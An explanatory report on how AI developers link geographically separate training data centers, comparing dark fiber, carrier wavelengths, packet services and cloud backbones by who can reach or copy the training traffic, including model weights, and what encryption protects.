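# Choosing and checking network links between AI training sites: dark fiber, carrier wavelengths and IP transit

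## Links between training sites and what travels over them

AI developers increasingly train a single model in several data centers at once. During training, the data centers exchange data over long-distance optical fiber. Few developers own all the fiber they depend on, and they get the rest from carriers, companies that sell communications capacity or fiber to others. A developer can lease bare strands and light them with its own equipment, buy a channel of light that the carrier runs, or send its packets across the public Internet. These options differ in price and in who can get at the traffic, which sometimes includes the complete model.

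### Why one run needs several sites

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until the model performs well. The chips that do this, called accelerators (mostly GPUs), use so much electricity that power has become the main limit on how many can be put in one place. In a talk reported by Converge Digest, Yawei Yin, a network developer at Microsoft, put traditional cloud data centers at 50 to 300 megawatts and new AI clusters at 1 to 5 gigawatts. Few sites can supply that much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* lists US gas power plants with spare capacity, and the most any of them could spare is about 800 megawatts. Requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process.

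Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run that avoids the power limits of a single site by using 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of fiber. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects developers to choose one large campus where they can get it, because every long link adds a point of failure and a lot of engineering work. The case for several sites is therefore weaker where a utility can deliver enough power to one.

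Training is also spread across sites for lesser reasons. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) cites scarce GPUs and regional differences in electricity prices. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) adds data sovereignty, because training data can stay in the country whose law requires it to, while the results of computing on it are sent abroad. Even a single cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), but those buildings are close together, and linking them is a much smaller problem than running a cable across several states.

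### What crosses between them

The heaviest regular load is synchronization traffic, the gradients or parameter updates that sites exchange to train one model together. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model. Each site computes a gradient, a proposed correction for every parameter, from its share of each batch of training data. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Epoch AI assumes a method of combining gradients that moves about one model's worth of data between neighboring sites each round. NVIDIA software first adds up the gradients inside each data center, so only the combined result has to travel between sites.

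Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, produces a different traffic pattern. One cluster updates the model while others run it to generate the attempts. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes two flows: attempts and scores go to the trainer, and updated weights (another word for parameters) come back, so the model itself crosses the link repeatedly.

Checkpoints and datasets also move between sites. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run from which the run can restart. It usually holds the weights and the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. The optimizer state can make a checkpoint several times as large as the weights alone.

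Code and management traffic use very little capacity. Code means the training software and its configuration. Management traffic is the logins, scheduler commands and status readings that staff use to run the machines, including the network equipment. The volume of traffic is a poor guide to its risk, because an administrator's password is only a few bytes long but may be more useful to an intruder than an hour of gradients.

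### Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft runs a network of this kind. Its AI WAN (wide area network) joins two data centers that it calls Fairwater, one in Wisconsin and one in Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Atlanta began operating in October 2025. Epoch AI lists the Wisconsin site as operational, with 369 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* gives the usual reason for linking sites, which is that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

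The same post reports over 120,000 new fiber miles across the US in one year. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* adds that the company's total mileage grew by more than 25%, and that it built some of the fiber for this network and repurposed some acquired years before. Microsoft says its Azure cloud service as a whole has more than 500,000 miles of fiber and an overall capacity of 18 petabits (18,000 terabits) per second.

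A fiber mile is normally one mile of one strand, so a cable with 144 strands adds 144 fiber miles for every mile of route, and Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles would fit into about 830 miles of route. SiliconANGLE put all 120,000 miles inside the Atlanta facility, which is not what Microsoft wrote. The capacity between Wisconsin and Atlanta can't be worked out from the published totals. Microsoft calls the fiber "dedicated", which establishes who uses it but not who owns the cable, who maintains it or who controls access to the buildings along the way.

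### One bit from end to end

Those questions are easier to ask once the reader knows the parts of a link. As an example, one bit of a gradient starts on an accelerator at the first site.

Data leaves through the accelerator's network card and passes through the building's switches to the site router, which chooses the link to the other site. If there is an encryptor, it comes next and scrambles the data with a key that only the two ends should hold. The encryptor may be a separate box or a function inside the router or the transponder.

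The transponder converts the electrical data into light of one wavelength. Other transponders use other wavelengths, and a filter combines them onto one strand of glass. Epoch AI assumes that each pair of strands, one for each direction, carries 64 wavelengths at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each. The strand leaves the building in a cable, usually alongside strands that carry other customers' traffic.

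Light weakens as it travels through fiber, so the cable typically surfaces every 80 to 100 km at an amplifier hut, a small roadside building where equipment boosts the light without converting it back into electrical data. The amplifier does not need to decode the data, but someone inside the hut can physically reach the fiber. Where several routes meet, the light passes through a remotely controlled optical switching node, which moves individual wavelengths from one fiber to another. At the far site, the same steps happen in reverse.

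| Part | Usual owner |
|---|---|
| Accelerator, switches, site router | The AI developer, or the cloud company it rents from |
| Encryptor | The same, unless the carrier sells encryption as part of its service |
| Transponder | Whoever lights the fiber: the customer on leased strands, the carrier if it sells a wavelength |
| Fiber strand and cable | A carrier; the largest cloud companies own some |
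| Amplifier hut | A carrier owns the building; whoever lights the fiber usually owns the amplifiers inside |
| Optical switching node | The carrier, or the customer if it runs its own optical network |
| Far site | The developer, a cloud company or a data center landlord |

Even a short link can involve several companies. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a GPU cluster split between two QTS data centers 83 km apart. WhiteFibre sells the computing, and the carrier Zayo provides the 12 strands of dark fiber (fiber supplied without transmission equipment) between the buildings. The route is about one amplifier span long, while a link from Wisconsin to Atlanta would need ten to thirteen amplifier huts.

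### What someone on the path could do

An adversary with access to this path could read weights, training data or passwords from the traffic. If they cannot read the traffic, they could still record it and keep the copy until the key leaks or the encryption is broken. Recording need not disturb the traffic, and the harm may come years later, so a customer who asks only whether anyone can read the link today will miss this risk.

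Altering the traffic takes more skill, and the damage depends on what is altered. The effect of one false gradient may be lost among many others, but the effect of false code will not. Tampering with updated weights is worse than it looks when sites save capacity by sending only the differences from the previous version. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes such a system, points out that each set of differences builds on the bits left by the last, so even a rare error persists into every later version. The paper is concerned with accidental errors, but a deliberate change would persist in the same way.

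The adversary could also delay the traffic or cut the link. In ordinary synchronized training, every site waits for the slowest. Mark Russinovich, a technology chief at Microsoft, says in the company's own account that one slow part leaves the rest of the GPUs idle. A deliberate cut could be mistaken for other damage. Converge Digest reported that Yin's examples of fiber damage included bullets, arrows, rodents, excavators and landslides. The adversary may also cut a link to push traffic onto a backup route that is easier to read. Encryption helps protect traffic from being read or altered, but it doesn't prevent a cut.

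### Three example links

How much any of this matters depends on the link, and three hypothetical ones cover most of the range.

Link A joins two campuses in the United States, 1,100 km apart, at 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s). The distance is similar to that between Microsoft's two sites, and the link would need only two of the 64 channels on a fiber pair at the channel speed Epoch AI assumes. Link B runs from northern Norway to London at 400 Gb/s, by land through Sweden instead of by a cable under the North Sea. Its customer would have to find out which countries it crosses after Sweden. Link C reaches a rented cluster over the public Internet at 20 Gb/s.

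A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 terabits. Dividing that by each link's capacity gives the time to send the model over it.

| Link | Capacity | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| A: two US campuses | 1.6 Tb/s | 10 seconds |
| B: northern Norway to London | 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds |
| C: rented cluster over the Internet | 20 Gb/s | 13 minutes 20 seconds |

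These are the shortest possible times, assuming the whole link is free and there is no overhead. Real transfers can be much slower. Jiang and colleagues report that a full trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 87.5 minutes to move between two regions of Amazon's cloud through its storage service, or about 3 Gb/s for 2 TB. Distance hardly affects the transfer time. Light takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, so 1,100 km adds 5.5 milliseconds. Real routes bend, however, and NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between sites about 1,000 km apart, twice what a straight fiber would give.

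#### How often the sites can synchronize

Even link A is too slow for a model of this size if the sites use the textbook method and exchange 2 TB after every batch. Each exchange would take 10 seconds, while a batch in Epoch AI's example takes about 5 seconds to process, so the accelerators would be idle at least half the time. Meeting Epoch AI's target of completing each exchange within a quarter of a second would take 64 Tb/s, forty times the capacity of link A. Using fewer bytes per parameter helps somewhat. Shah and Blier (2026) estimate in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* that exchanging a trillion one-byte parameters every second would take about 10 Tb/s.

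NVIDIA trained a model of 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 km apart, with 1,536 GPUs in each. It kept over 96% of the throughput of a single site by sending the gradients in chunks while computation continued. NVIDIA published the link's delay but not its capacity, so the experiment shows that the distance is tolerable without showing how much bandwidth is needed.

The other option is to synchronize less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each site train on its own for a while. The method divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step, so each fragment crosses the link once every 24 steps. A site that falls behind or drops out no longer stops the others, which also makes a cut link much less disruptive. For a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, one fragment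 is about 83 gigabytes (GB) and takes 0.4 seconds to send on link A, 1.7 on link B and 33 on link C. With 5-second steps, links A and B can send each fragment well before the next is due, but link C would need at least 160 steps to send the whole model once.

It is uncertain whether the method works at that size, because it has been compared with ordinary training only up to 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026), however, used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with 2 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth. If the bandwidth needed grows in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need roughly 170 to 420 Gb/s, about what link B offers.

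Link C suits reinforcement learning better. Jiang and colleagues measured six models and found that only 0.6 to 1.2% of the stored values changed in a step, so the sender has little to transmit if the receiver already has the previous version. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a hundredfold reduction in update size, from 14 GB to 140 MB, and a live deployment over the public Internet. The same reduction would shrink 2 TB to 20 GB, which would take 8 seconds to send over link C.

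#### How fast a complete model could leave

The same transfer times apply to theft. An intruder inside one of the sites who could use all of link A could send the weights out in 10 seconds. Using only 1% of the link's capacity, which might pass for ordinary variation, the theft would take under 17 minutes on link A, 67 minutes on link B and 22 hours on link C. Defenders have less time to notice a theft over a faster link, and very little if the link is fast enough for training.

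An adversary on the path can copy traffic without sending anything. When sites exchange fragments of the model, a full set crosses the link every 24 steps, or every two minutes at 5 seconds a step. Recording everything would take far more storage, since link A at full load carries about 17,000 TB a day in each direction. But an adversary who knows when a checkpoint will be sent needs to record only that transfer, and 2 TB of weights fit on a single drive.

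Someone who has one complete earlier copy of the model and every set of differences since can reconstruct the current model, so sending only differences protects it less than it seems to. Without an earlier copy, the differences are of little use, because each set applies only to the version the trainer computed it from.

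## Who can reach the traffic under each way of buying a link

Who can copy the traffic on a link depends mainly on who runs the equipment along it, and much less on who pays for the fiber. A developer that runs its own equipment on dark fiber has to worry about people who can physically reach the cable. If it buys a wavelength or IP transit instead, it also has to worry about people who can log in to the carrier's equipment remotely.

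### Physical and remote access

Anyone with physical access to a fiber can tap it. *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (2022) lists several techniques. The easiest to hide uses a commercially available clip-on coupler, which bends the fiber slightly so that some light leaks out. Technicians normally inspect fiber by sending light pulses down it and measuring the reflections, but this method is poor at finding such a tap.

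Taps are hard to detect partly because healthy fiber already loses light in many places. FiberLight's *Dark Fiber Lease Product Rider* (2023), the standard terms of a US carrier, allows a single splice (a joint between two lengths of fiber) to lose up to 0.35 decibels, or about 8% of the light. A tap that took 1% would add only 0.04 decibels of loss. An intruder with an amplifier may be able to read the signal from that 1% if the tap is close to a hut, where the light is strongest. A test result within the contract's limits is therefore almost no evidence that a link is untapped. To detect a tap, the customer would have to measure each section when the link is new and look into small changes later, some of which will come from ordinary repairs.

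An intruder also has to get the copied data away from the site. On a link as fast as A, a device hidden in a manhole would need power and either a great deal of storage or a fast connection of its own. These needs are much easier to meet in buildings where a carrier already has racks, electricity and spare capacity, which is one reason to worry more about huts and switching nodes than about the open cable between them.

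Remote access avoids most of these problems. Someone who can log in to the right equipment doesn't have to travel and may be able to use the same account on many links. They could copy the traffic only for the ten seconds that a trillion-parameter model takes to cross link A. The only trace may be a log entry on a system that the same company administers.

### Strands that the customer lights itself

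The customer has the most control when it owns both the cable and the conduit, the buried pipe that holds the cable. It chooses the route, builds the equipment huts, lights the fiber with its own equipment and decides who may open a splice. No other company needs a login to the equipment along the path. Outsiders can still reach the cable, because contractors usually build and repair it, and it crosses land, bridges and rail corridors that belong to others.

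Few developers can do this over long distances, so they pay to use strands in a carrier's cable. For long terms they usually take an indefeasible right of use (IRU), an exclusive right to use particular strands that someone else owns and maintains. Fetterolf explains in *Choosing the Right Optical Transport for the AI Era* that the customer can pay once and treat the payment as a capital investment, which makes an IRU look much like ownership in the accounts. However, a contract with the carrier Cogent defines an IRU as a right that does not convey legal title to the fibers.

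Level 3 and Savvis' *Long Haul IRU Agreement* (2000) shows how limited the right can be. Level 3, a carrier that is now part of Lumen, granted the hosting company Savvis use of fiber between dozens of US and Canadian cities for 20 years. Level 3 could choose the path between the end points and get any part of it from another company. It could move Savvis to different strands on 120 days' notice, or without notice if Savvis had not yet connected equipment to them. It could end the agreement if Savvis sought protection from its creditors, or did nothing about a breach for 30 days after a warning. The strands went back to Level 3 at the end of the term. Other IRUs may give customers stronger rights, but the word "indefeasible" doesn't guarantee them.

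A dark fiber lease gives much the same access as an IRU, but for a shorter time. Fetterolf's cost model uses leases for terms under 15 years and IRUs for longer ones. Under the FiberLight lease, FiberLight or another owner keeps title to the strands, cable and manholes. Under WIN's *Dark Fiber Services*, the carrier keeps all title. With an IRU or a lease, the customer runs the transponders and amplifiers, so the carrier's staff don't need accounts on any equipment that handles the signal.

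### How private dark fiber is

A dark fiber strand carries no other customer's signal, and the carrier has no equipment connected to it that reads the data. Sellers describe dark fiber as private, and some go further. Zayo refers on its website to "fully owned dark fiber", and *Optimizing DCI for AI Growth* (2026), a post by the equipment vendor Ribbon, claims that leasing it "grants total network visibility and control". These descriptions are fair about the light in the strand but misleading about the buildings and manholes it passes through.

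The huts are the main weakness. Under the Savvis agreement, the cable entered and left each hut in Level 3's part of the building. It ended there on Level 3's connection panel, and short cables connected the customer's strands from the panel to the customer's rack. Anyone working in Level 3's space could therefore reach the strands at a connector before the strands reached any equipment the customer controlled. Link A could be exposed in the same way at every hut on its route.

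The carrier also decides who enters its buildings. FiberLight's customers may visit their racks at any hour, but only with an escort. FiberLight may enter a customer's space for its own maintenance with reasonable notice, and other customers may have equipment in the same building. Level 3 monitored the entrances of its huts remotely around the clock. This helps guard against strangers, but it helps a customer who distrusts the carrier only if someone other than the carrier can check the records.

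Repair crews can also reach the fiber. FiberLight bars customers from its manholes, does all the splicing on its main cables and may hand any of its duties to a subcontractor. Savvis had a right to be present during maintenance, but Level 3 had to reach an urgent fault within four hours, and few customers could get their own person to a remote roadside in that time. Level 3 could also make a temporary splice and come back later to make a permanent one, in which case a single cable cut would give crews two legitimate occasions to open the cable.

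Even a customer that owns its amplifiers may depend on outsiders to maintain them. A developer is unlikely to keep technicians near every hut on a route as long as link A's. Lumen sells on-site work by field technicians, who may come from a third party. An attacker could also get in through the customer's own staff, because they log in to the amplifiers and transponders remotely. Fetterolf assumes that a dark fiber customer needs a network operations center staffed day and night. A customer that hires another company to run that center gives that company the remote access it avoided giving the carrier.

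Dark fiber is still much safer than most of the alternatives. To copy the signal, someone at the carrier has to go to the right place and attach something to the right strand. An intruder who breaks into the carrier's network from abroad can find out where the strand runs, or perhaps cut the power to a hut, but can't read the traffic remotely.

### Optical equipment run by the carrier

In a managed optical fiber network, the carrier dedicates fiber and optical equipment to one customer but builds and runs them itself. In Lumen's version, the customer pays for the equipment but Lumen's staff manage the transponders and amplifiers, so the customer has less control over access than it would with dark fiber. Fetterolf, who compares three Lumen services, writes that the customer gets the same architectural control as with dark fiber, which may be true of capacity and layout. Fetterolf also describes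 the fiber as "dedicated or quasi-dedicated", so a buyer would need to know which it is getting.

Ribbon points out that the carrier can offer a portal where the customer sees the state of the network in real time, which helps with spotting faults. But the portal displays what the carrier's management system reports, and the carrier's administrators still control the settings.

#### When the carrier runs the transponder

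The type of exposure depends on who runs the transponders. If the customer runs them, its signal passes through the carrier's buildings only as light, and an eavesdropper needs a receiver that matches the customer's transponder. Kaeval, Fehenberger and colleagues (2021) mention in *QoT Assessment of the Optical Spectrum as a Service* that modern transponders have thousands of possible configurations. This makes eavesdropping harder, but it is weak protection because the eavesdropper can buy the same model and work out the settings.

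If the carrier runs the transponders, the customer plugs its router into the carrier's port and sends ordinary data. The carrier's equipment recovers the data at the far end and corrects transmission errors. People who control that equipment may be able to copy the data in a directly usable form unless the customer encrypted it first. The same risk exists partway along a long route, wherever the carrier regenerates the signal by converting it to electrical data and back to clean it up.

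What someone can do with only a login depends on the equipment model. A simple transponder may have nowhere to send a copy of the traffic. Larger carrier systems can often duplicate a customer's signal on command, because carriers sell protected services that send the same data over two routes. The copy would still have to go to a free port connected to a device that can receive the whole stream.

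A customer can keep the carrier from reaching the electrical signal by supplying and running its own transponders, either on a managed network or on an optical system shared with other customers.

#### The customer's own wavelength

This arrangement is called an alien wavelength, or spectrum as a service when the customer gets a wider band that can hold several wavelengths. Kaeval and colleagues describe a division of work in which the customer owns and controls the transponders and the carrier controls everything between them. *Alien wavelength technique to enhance GARR optical network* (2018) describes the same division for the Italian research network, with the host running the amplifiers, filters and switching nodes.

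Less of the equipment is dedicated to the customer than on a managed network, and other customers' wavelengths travel on the same strand. But the carrier never handles the customer's signal electrically, so this option can be better for confidentiality.

The difference could matter for link B. According to Kaeval and colleagues, connections between the national networks of small EU countries typically need regeneration at the borders, which a continuous path of light avoids. They tested 17 links on live networks, the longest 5,738 km, so distance alone doesn't rule out such a path. Removing a regeneration point leaves one fewer place where a foreign carrier holds the data in electrical form. However, the customer may not learn which buildings its light passes through. Operators hesitate to give out precise site locations before a contract is signed, because the information could also help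 attackers.

Keeping the data in optical form doesn't completely prevent remote copying either. Operators can reconfigure an optical switching node remotely, as Ciena's *What is ROADM?* explains, and some nodes split the light in normal operation. Gazettabyte's *Technology briefing* describes a broadcast-and-select design, in which a splitter sends all the wavelengths arriving on a fiber to every output of the node. Newer designs send each wavelength only where it is needed, mainly because splitters waste light, but they may still split the light where wavelengths leave the network. In the first flexible nodes of this type, according to Nokia's *Understanding ROADM add/drop architectures*, splitters pass the wavelengths from each direction to every customer port, where a switch selects the direction.

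Neither Gazettabyte nor Nokia discusses interception, but the designs seem to let a carrier pick up a customer's wavelength by changing settings remotely, without interrupting the original signal. Someone would first have to connect a matching receiver to a spare port. A customer who wants to rule this out needs to know which type of node is on its route and what is connected to the spare ports.

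#### Carrier wavelength service

With an ordinary wavelength service, the carrier supplies the transponders too. In Lumen's version, several customers share one pair of strands, each customer has its own channels, and Lumen owns and operates the optical equipment. Fetterolf gives 400 Gb/s as the typical unit, so link A would need four channels and link B one.

This service combines the exposures just described, since the carrier handles the data electrically at both ends and the light passes through shared amplifiers and switching nodes. In return, the customer has less work and gets a path without any equipment that forwards packets. As Fetterolf notes, no routing protocol can change the path, so a false announcement on the Internet can't divert the traffic. But staff at the carrier's operations center can still move the channel to a different fiber.

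### Services that forward packets

Carrier Ethernet carries frames, the units of data on an Ethernet network, between a customer's sites through the carrier's switches. A private routed network carries IP packets instead, and the carrier's routers keep each customer's addresses in a separate table. "Private" here means that other customers can't see the traffic, but the carrier can. The separation depends on settings in shared equipment, so a configuration mistake could connect two customers' networks.

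In *Impact of AI traffic in transport networks*, a presentation from the equipment maker Cisco, Teixeira (2025) gives 100 Gb/s as the upper limit for shared routed services and recommends optical links above that. Links A and B would be too fast for such a service, but link C, at 20 Gb/s, could use one instead of the public Internet.

#### Copying by configuration alone

The second change in kind comes when the carrier forwards packets. A router already reads each packet's address and can send it out of any port, so sending a second copy is a small extra step. Carrier routers and switches commonly have port mirroring, which duplicates packets so that engineers can diagnose faults. Many models can also wrap the copies in new packets and send them to a machine elsewhere. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can then copy the traffic without visiting the site, having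 a matching receiver or understanding the optics.

An eavesdropper with access to a router can also copy traffic selectively. Someone who taps a wavelength has to take in the whole stream and sort it afterwards. A router can filter for packets between two addresses, so an eavesdropper could copy the traffic of the server that stores checkpoints and ignore the gradients. The copies use capacity, and in a large carrier's network an extra 1.6 Tb/s would probably be noticed, but an extra 20 Gb/s might not. The developer therefore can't rely on the volume of its training traffic for protection if the valuable part is small and easy to identify.

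Traffic is also easier to alter on a routed path than on a purely optical one. To change data on an optical path, an attacker has to insert equipment into the fiber, which interrupts the signal. A router can drop or redirect chosen packets in normal operation, and an attacker can use this to send them through a machine that modifies them.

#### IP transit

IP transit gives more parties access to the traffic, because it forwards the customer's packets to the rest of the Internet through shared routers. If the other site buys its connection from the same carrier, the packets may stay within that carrier's network. Otherwise they pass through at least one more network and often several, and the customer has a contract only with the first. Each network's operator can configure its routers to copy the packets. The path may differ between the two directions and can change without notice, so a list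 of who can reach the traffic may soon be out of date. Outsiders can sometimes also divert the traffic to themselves by announcing false routes.

### A cloud provider's private backbone

A developer that rents computing in two regions of the same cloud usually gets the link between them as part of the service. Microsoft stated in an older post about its global network that Azure traffic between its data centers stays on that network and off the Internet. This removes unknown networks from the path, but the developer has to trust the cloud provider instead of a carrier.

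Using a cloud provider's backbone may add little risk if both sites are in that provider's cloud. The provider already runs the buildings and servers that hold the weights, so its administrators may have easier ways to reach the weights than through the network. But the backbone concentrates access. Microsoft described central software that controls when each service sends traffic and how much it sends, down to the network card of an individual server. People who administer such a system can reach much more of the network than a technician in a hut along the fiber route.

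If only one end is in the cloud, Link C's customer could replace the Internet with a private connection into the cloud provider's network, such as Microsoft's ExpressRoute. The customer still has to get its traffic to a site where the provider accepts these connections. It often uses a carrier's service to do so, and then has to trust both the carrier and the cloud provider. It also can't see which carriers supply the fiber under the cloud provider's backbone, and has no contract with them.

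### The options compared

The table assumes the usual form of each service. Remote copying means copying without anyone going to the site at the time.

| Option | Who owns the strand | Who runs amplifiers / transponders | Who can log in remotely | Who can copy remotely | What other customers share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cable in own conduit | Customer | Customer / customer | Customer | Customer | Nothing, unless the owner sells spare strands |
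| IRU strands | Carrier, or a company it buys from | Customer / customer | Customer | Customer | Cable and huts |
| Dark fiber lease | Carrier, or a company it buys from | Customer / customer | Customer | Customer | Cable and huts |
| Managed optical fiber network | Carrier, or a company it buys from | Carrier / carrier | Carrier | Carrier, if its equipment can duplicate the signal | Cable and huts |
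| Customer's own wavelength | Carrier or carriers | Carrier / customer | Carrier for the line, customer for the transponders | Carrier at some nodes, with a receiver already installed | Strand, amplifiers and switching nodes |
| Carrier wavelength service | Carrier, or a company it buys from | Carrier / carrier | Carrier | Carrier, if its equipment can duplicate the signal | Strand, amplifiers and switching nodes |
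| Carrier Ethernet or private routed network | Carrier, or a company it buys from | Carrier / carrier | Carrier | Carrier, by configuration | All of these, plus switches or routers |
| IP transit | Usually several companies | Each network, or its suppliers | Each network for its own part | Any network on the path, by configuration | All of these, plus the routes themselves |
| Cloud provider's backbone | Cloud provider or its carriers | Usually the cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, by configuration | Routers and lines, with the cloud's other customers |

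In the table, "Customer" includes any contractor or equipment vendor to whom the customer gives a login, and any intruder who steals one. Each row covers only the part of a link bought under that name. A link often combines several types, such as dark fiber for most of the distance and a carrier wavelength where no strands were available, and the weakest part determines who can reach the traffic.

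### How much of a hyperscaler's network is its own

The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, often describe their networks as their own. Microsoft says in its post that it "owns and runs" one of the largest backbones in the world and invests in "private fiber (sometimes called dark fiber)" for its land and undersea routes. Dark fiber can belong to the company using it or to a carrier, so "owns" may refer to the network Microsoft built on the fiber rather than to the cables.

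There is good evidence that carriers own much of the fiber. Microsoft's custom network from Lumen includes dedicated access to existing Lumen fiber as well as new fiber (IEEE ComSoc, *Microsoft choses Lumen’s fiber based Private Connectivity Fabric℠*, 2024). Verizon is building routes between Amazon's data centers (Reuters, *Verizon, AWS expand tie up with new fiber network*, 2025), and Amazon also uses Lumen, Zayo and AT&T (IEEE ComSoc, *Verizon to build new, long-haul, high-capacity fiber pathways*).

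Google is perhaps the clearest example because its network is already so large. A commentary reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* (2026) credits Google with more than two million miles of lit fiber and investments in 33 subsea cables. Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026) reports that Google nevertheless agreed in July 2026 to pay Verizon "well in excess of a billion dollars" to use dark fiber between data centers. "Lit" means only that Google sends light through the fiber, which it could do for all of those miles without owning any of them.

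For some parts of its network, Meta has done more of the building itself. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes two fiber rings that the company built in advance around a metropolitan area and connected to long-haul routes, so that new data centers could join quickly. For the long-haul part, Facebook's *Building backbone network infrastructure* listed three methods: using partners' existing cables, investing jointly in new ones, and leading the construction of a new route. Only the last comes close to the first row of the table, and even then the lead investor might not own every strand.

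A customer that pays for a new route doesn't always own it. Zayo is building 8,000 route miles, backed by a commitment from one AI infrastructure company, and it will "build, own, and operate all routes". The project includes more than 15 million fiber miles, an average of nearly 1,900 strands along each mile of route. One customer is unlikely to use them all, so other companies' strands will probably run through the same huts and manholes. Zayo's customers include all the major hyperscalers and the big AI labs, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI*. Rivals that each call their network private may therefore depend on the same repair crews.

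None of these announcements gives the share of a network that the hyperscaler owns outright. That share probably varies a great deal between campus, city and long-haul routes, and an average would not show who can reach the traffic on a particular link. Even if Microsoft lights every strand of its link between Wisconsin and Atlanta itself, the link could still pass through a carrier's buildings along the whole route.

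## What encryption settles and what still depends on the carrier

Carriers' staff can reach most long links somewhere, so a customer might encrypt everything before it leaves the building rather than worry about the fiber. Anyone who copies the traffic then gets only ciphertext, which is useless without the key. This is the strongest argument against paying for dark fiber or a private cable, and it largely holds for keeping data secret if the customer runs the encryption itself. But an eavesdropper may be able to decrypt a recording years later. Encryption also may not hide how much traffic the link carries, and it doesn't keep the link working.

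### How encryption protects a link

The customer puts an encryptor at each site. When the link starts up, the two devices prove their identities to each other, usually with certificates that state which key belongs to which device. They then carry out a key exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both calculate the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the public values can't feasibly calculate it. The encryptors turn the secret into a session key and use it to encrypt the data, usually with the AES cipher. They also add a check value to each block, so the far end can reject anything altered on the way.

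Many routers and transponders can encrypt traffic in hardware at full speed, so encryption doesn't have to slow down even link A. The customer can encrypt at several levels, and the level determines what an observer can still see.

| What the customer encrypts | Where it works | What an observer still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Everything its own transponder sends | Dark fiber, customer's own wavelength | A constant stream that looks the same whether busy or idle |
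| Ethernet frames (a standard called MACsec) | The same, plus carrier wavelengths and some Carrier Ethernet | Size and timing of frames |
| IP packets (a standard called IPsec) | Any option, including the Internet | Size and timing of packets, and the addresses of the two encryptors |

With such encryption in place, a carrier's administrator who copies a wavelength gets the same useless data as someone who taps the fiber with a clip-on coupler in a manhole. Encryption helps most on link C, because the customer can't list the networks its packets pass through.

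### When the argument holds

The customer has to create and keep the keys itself, on equipment that only its own staff can log in to. A contractor who runs the customer's network operations, or a vendor with a support login, may be able to take a key without touching the fiber. A typical AES key is only 32 bytes long, and whoever has it can read everything encrypted with it.

Each end must also check the other's identity. Otherwise someone on the path could exchange keys separately with each site, decrypt the traffic, and encrypt it again before passing it on, and the link would still appear to be working and encrypted at both ends. The customer should issue its own certificates for this check, because an attacker who diverts Internet routes can sometimes trick a public certificate authority into issuing a false one. With only two sites, staff can also carry a shared secret from one to the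 other by hand.

Finally, the encryptors must be in rooms that the customer controls, because the data is readable everywhere between the servers and the encryptor. In a landlord's building, the cable to the carrier often runs through shared rooms, so the customer should encrypt the data before it leaves the customer's locked area. Link C's customer can't fully meet this condition. It can stop every carrier on the path from reading the data, but the company that rents out the cluster controls the building and machines where the data is decrypted.

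Even good encryption equipment can leave the link unprotected if the customer configures it badly. Some devices have a setting that lets traffic through unencrypted when they can't establish a secure session, so an attacker who can interrupt the session could cause traffic to be sent unencrypted. A backup route that bypasses the encryptors has the same weakness.

Dark fiber also creates traffic that the site encryptors don't cover. The customer has to manage its amplifiers remotely, and the management signal usually travels on a separate wavelength that ends at each hut. Someone who breaks into a hut might use that signal to reach the customer's management network, so the signal needs its own encryption and strict limits on which systems it can reach. A customer that buys a wavelength has no amplifiers to manage.

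### Encryption that the carrier sells

Carriers also sell wavelengths with encryption included. The carrier's equipment encrypts the customer's data at one end and decrypts it at the other. This protects the data from someone who taps the cable or breaks into a hut, but not from people who control the carrier's equipment. They could copy the data before the equipment encrypts it, take the key or turn the encryption off.

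Some carriers let customers set the encryption keys through a separate login. This keeps the keys from most of the carrier's staff, but the carrier still supplies the software and has physical access to the encryption device. A customer that wants protection from the carrier should treat this service as unencrypted. Setting its own keys may still make a legal difference, because US intercept law requires a carrier to decrypt traffic only if it supplied the encryption and can undo it.

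The carrier's encryption is still a useful addition to the customer's own. When a carrier advertises a link only as "encrypted," it leaves out what the customer most needs to know: who holds the keys and where the data is still readable.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

In ordinary synchronized training, the sites exchange a large burst of data after each batch. Without decrypting anything, someone who can count the bytes can tell when a run starts, stalls or ends. The size of the bursts may also reveal how large the model is. If each exchange moves about one model's worth of data, a 2 TB burst suggests a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, or two trillion at 1 byte. An unusually large transfer at regular intervals is probably a checkpoint, so an eavesdropper can work out which traffic to record.

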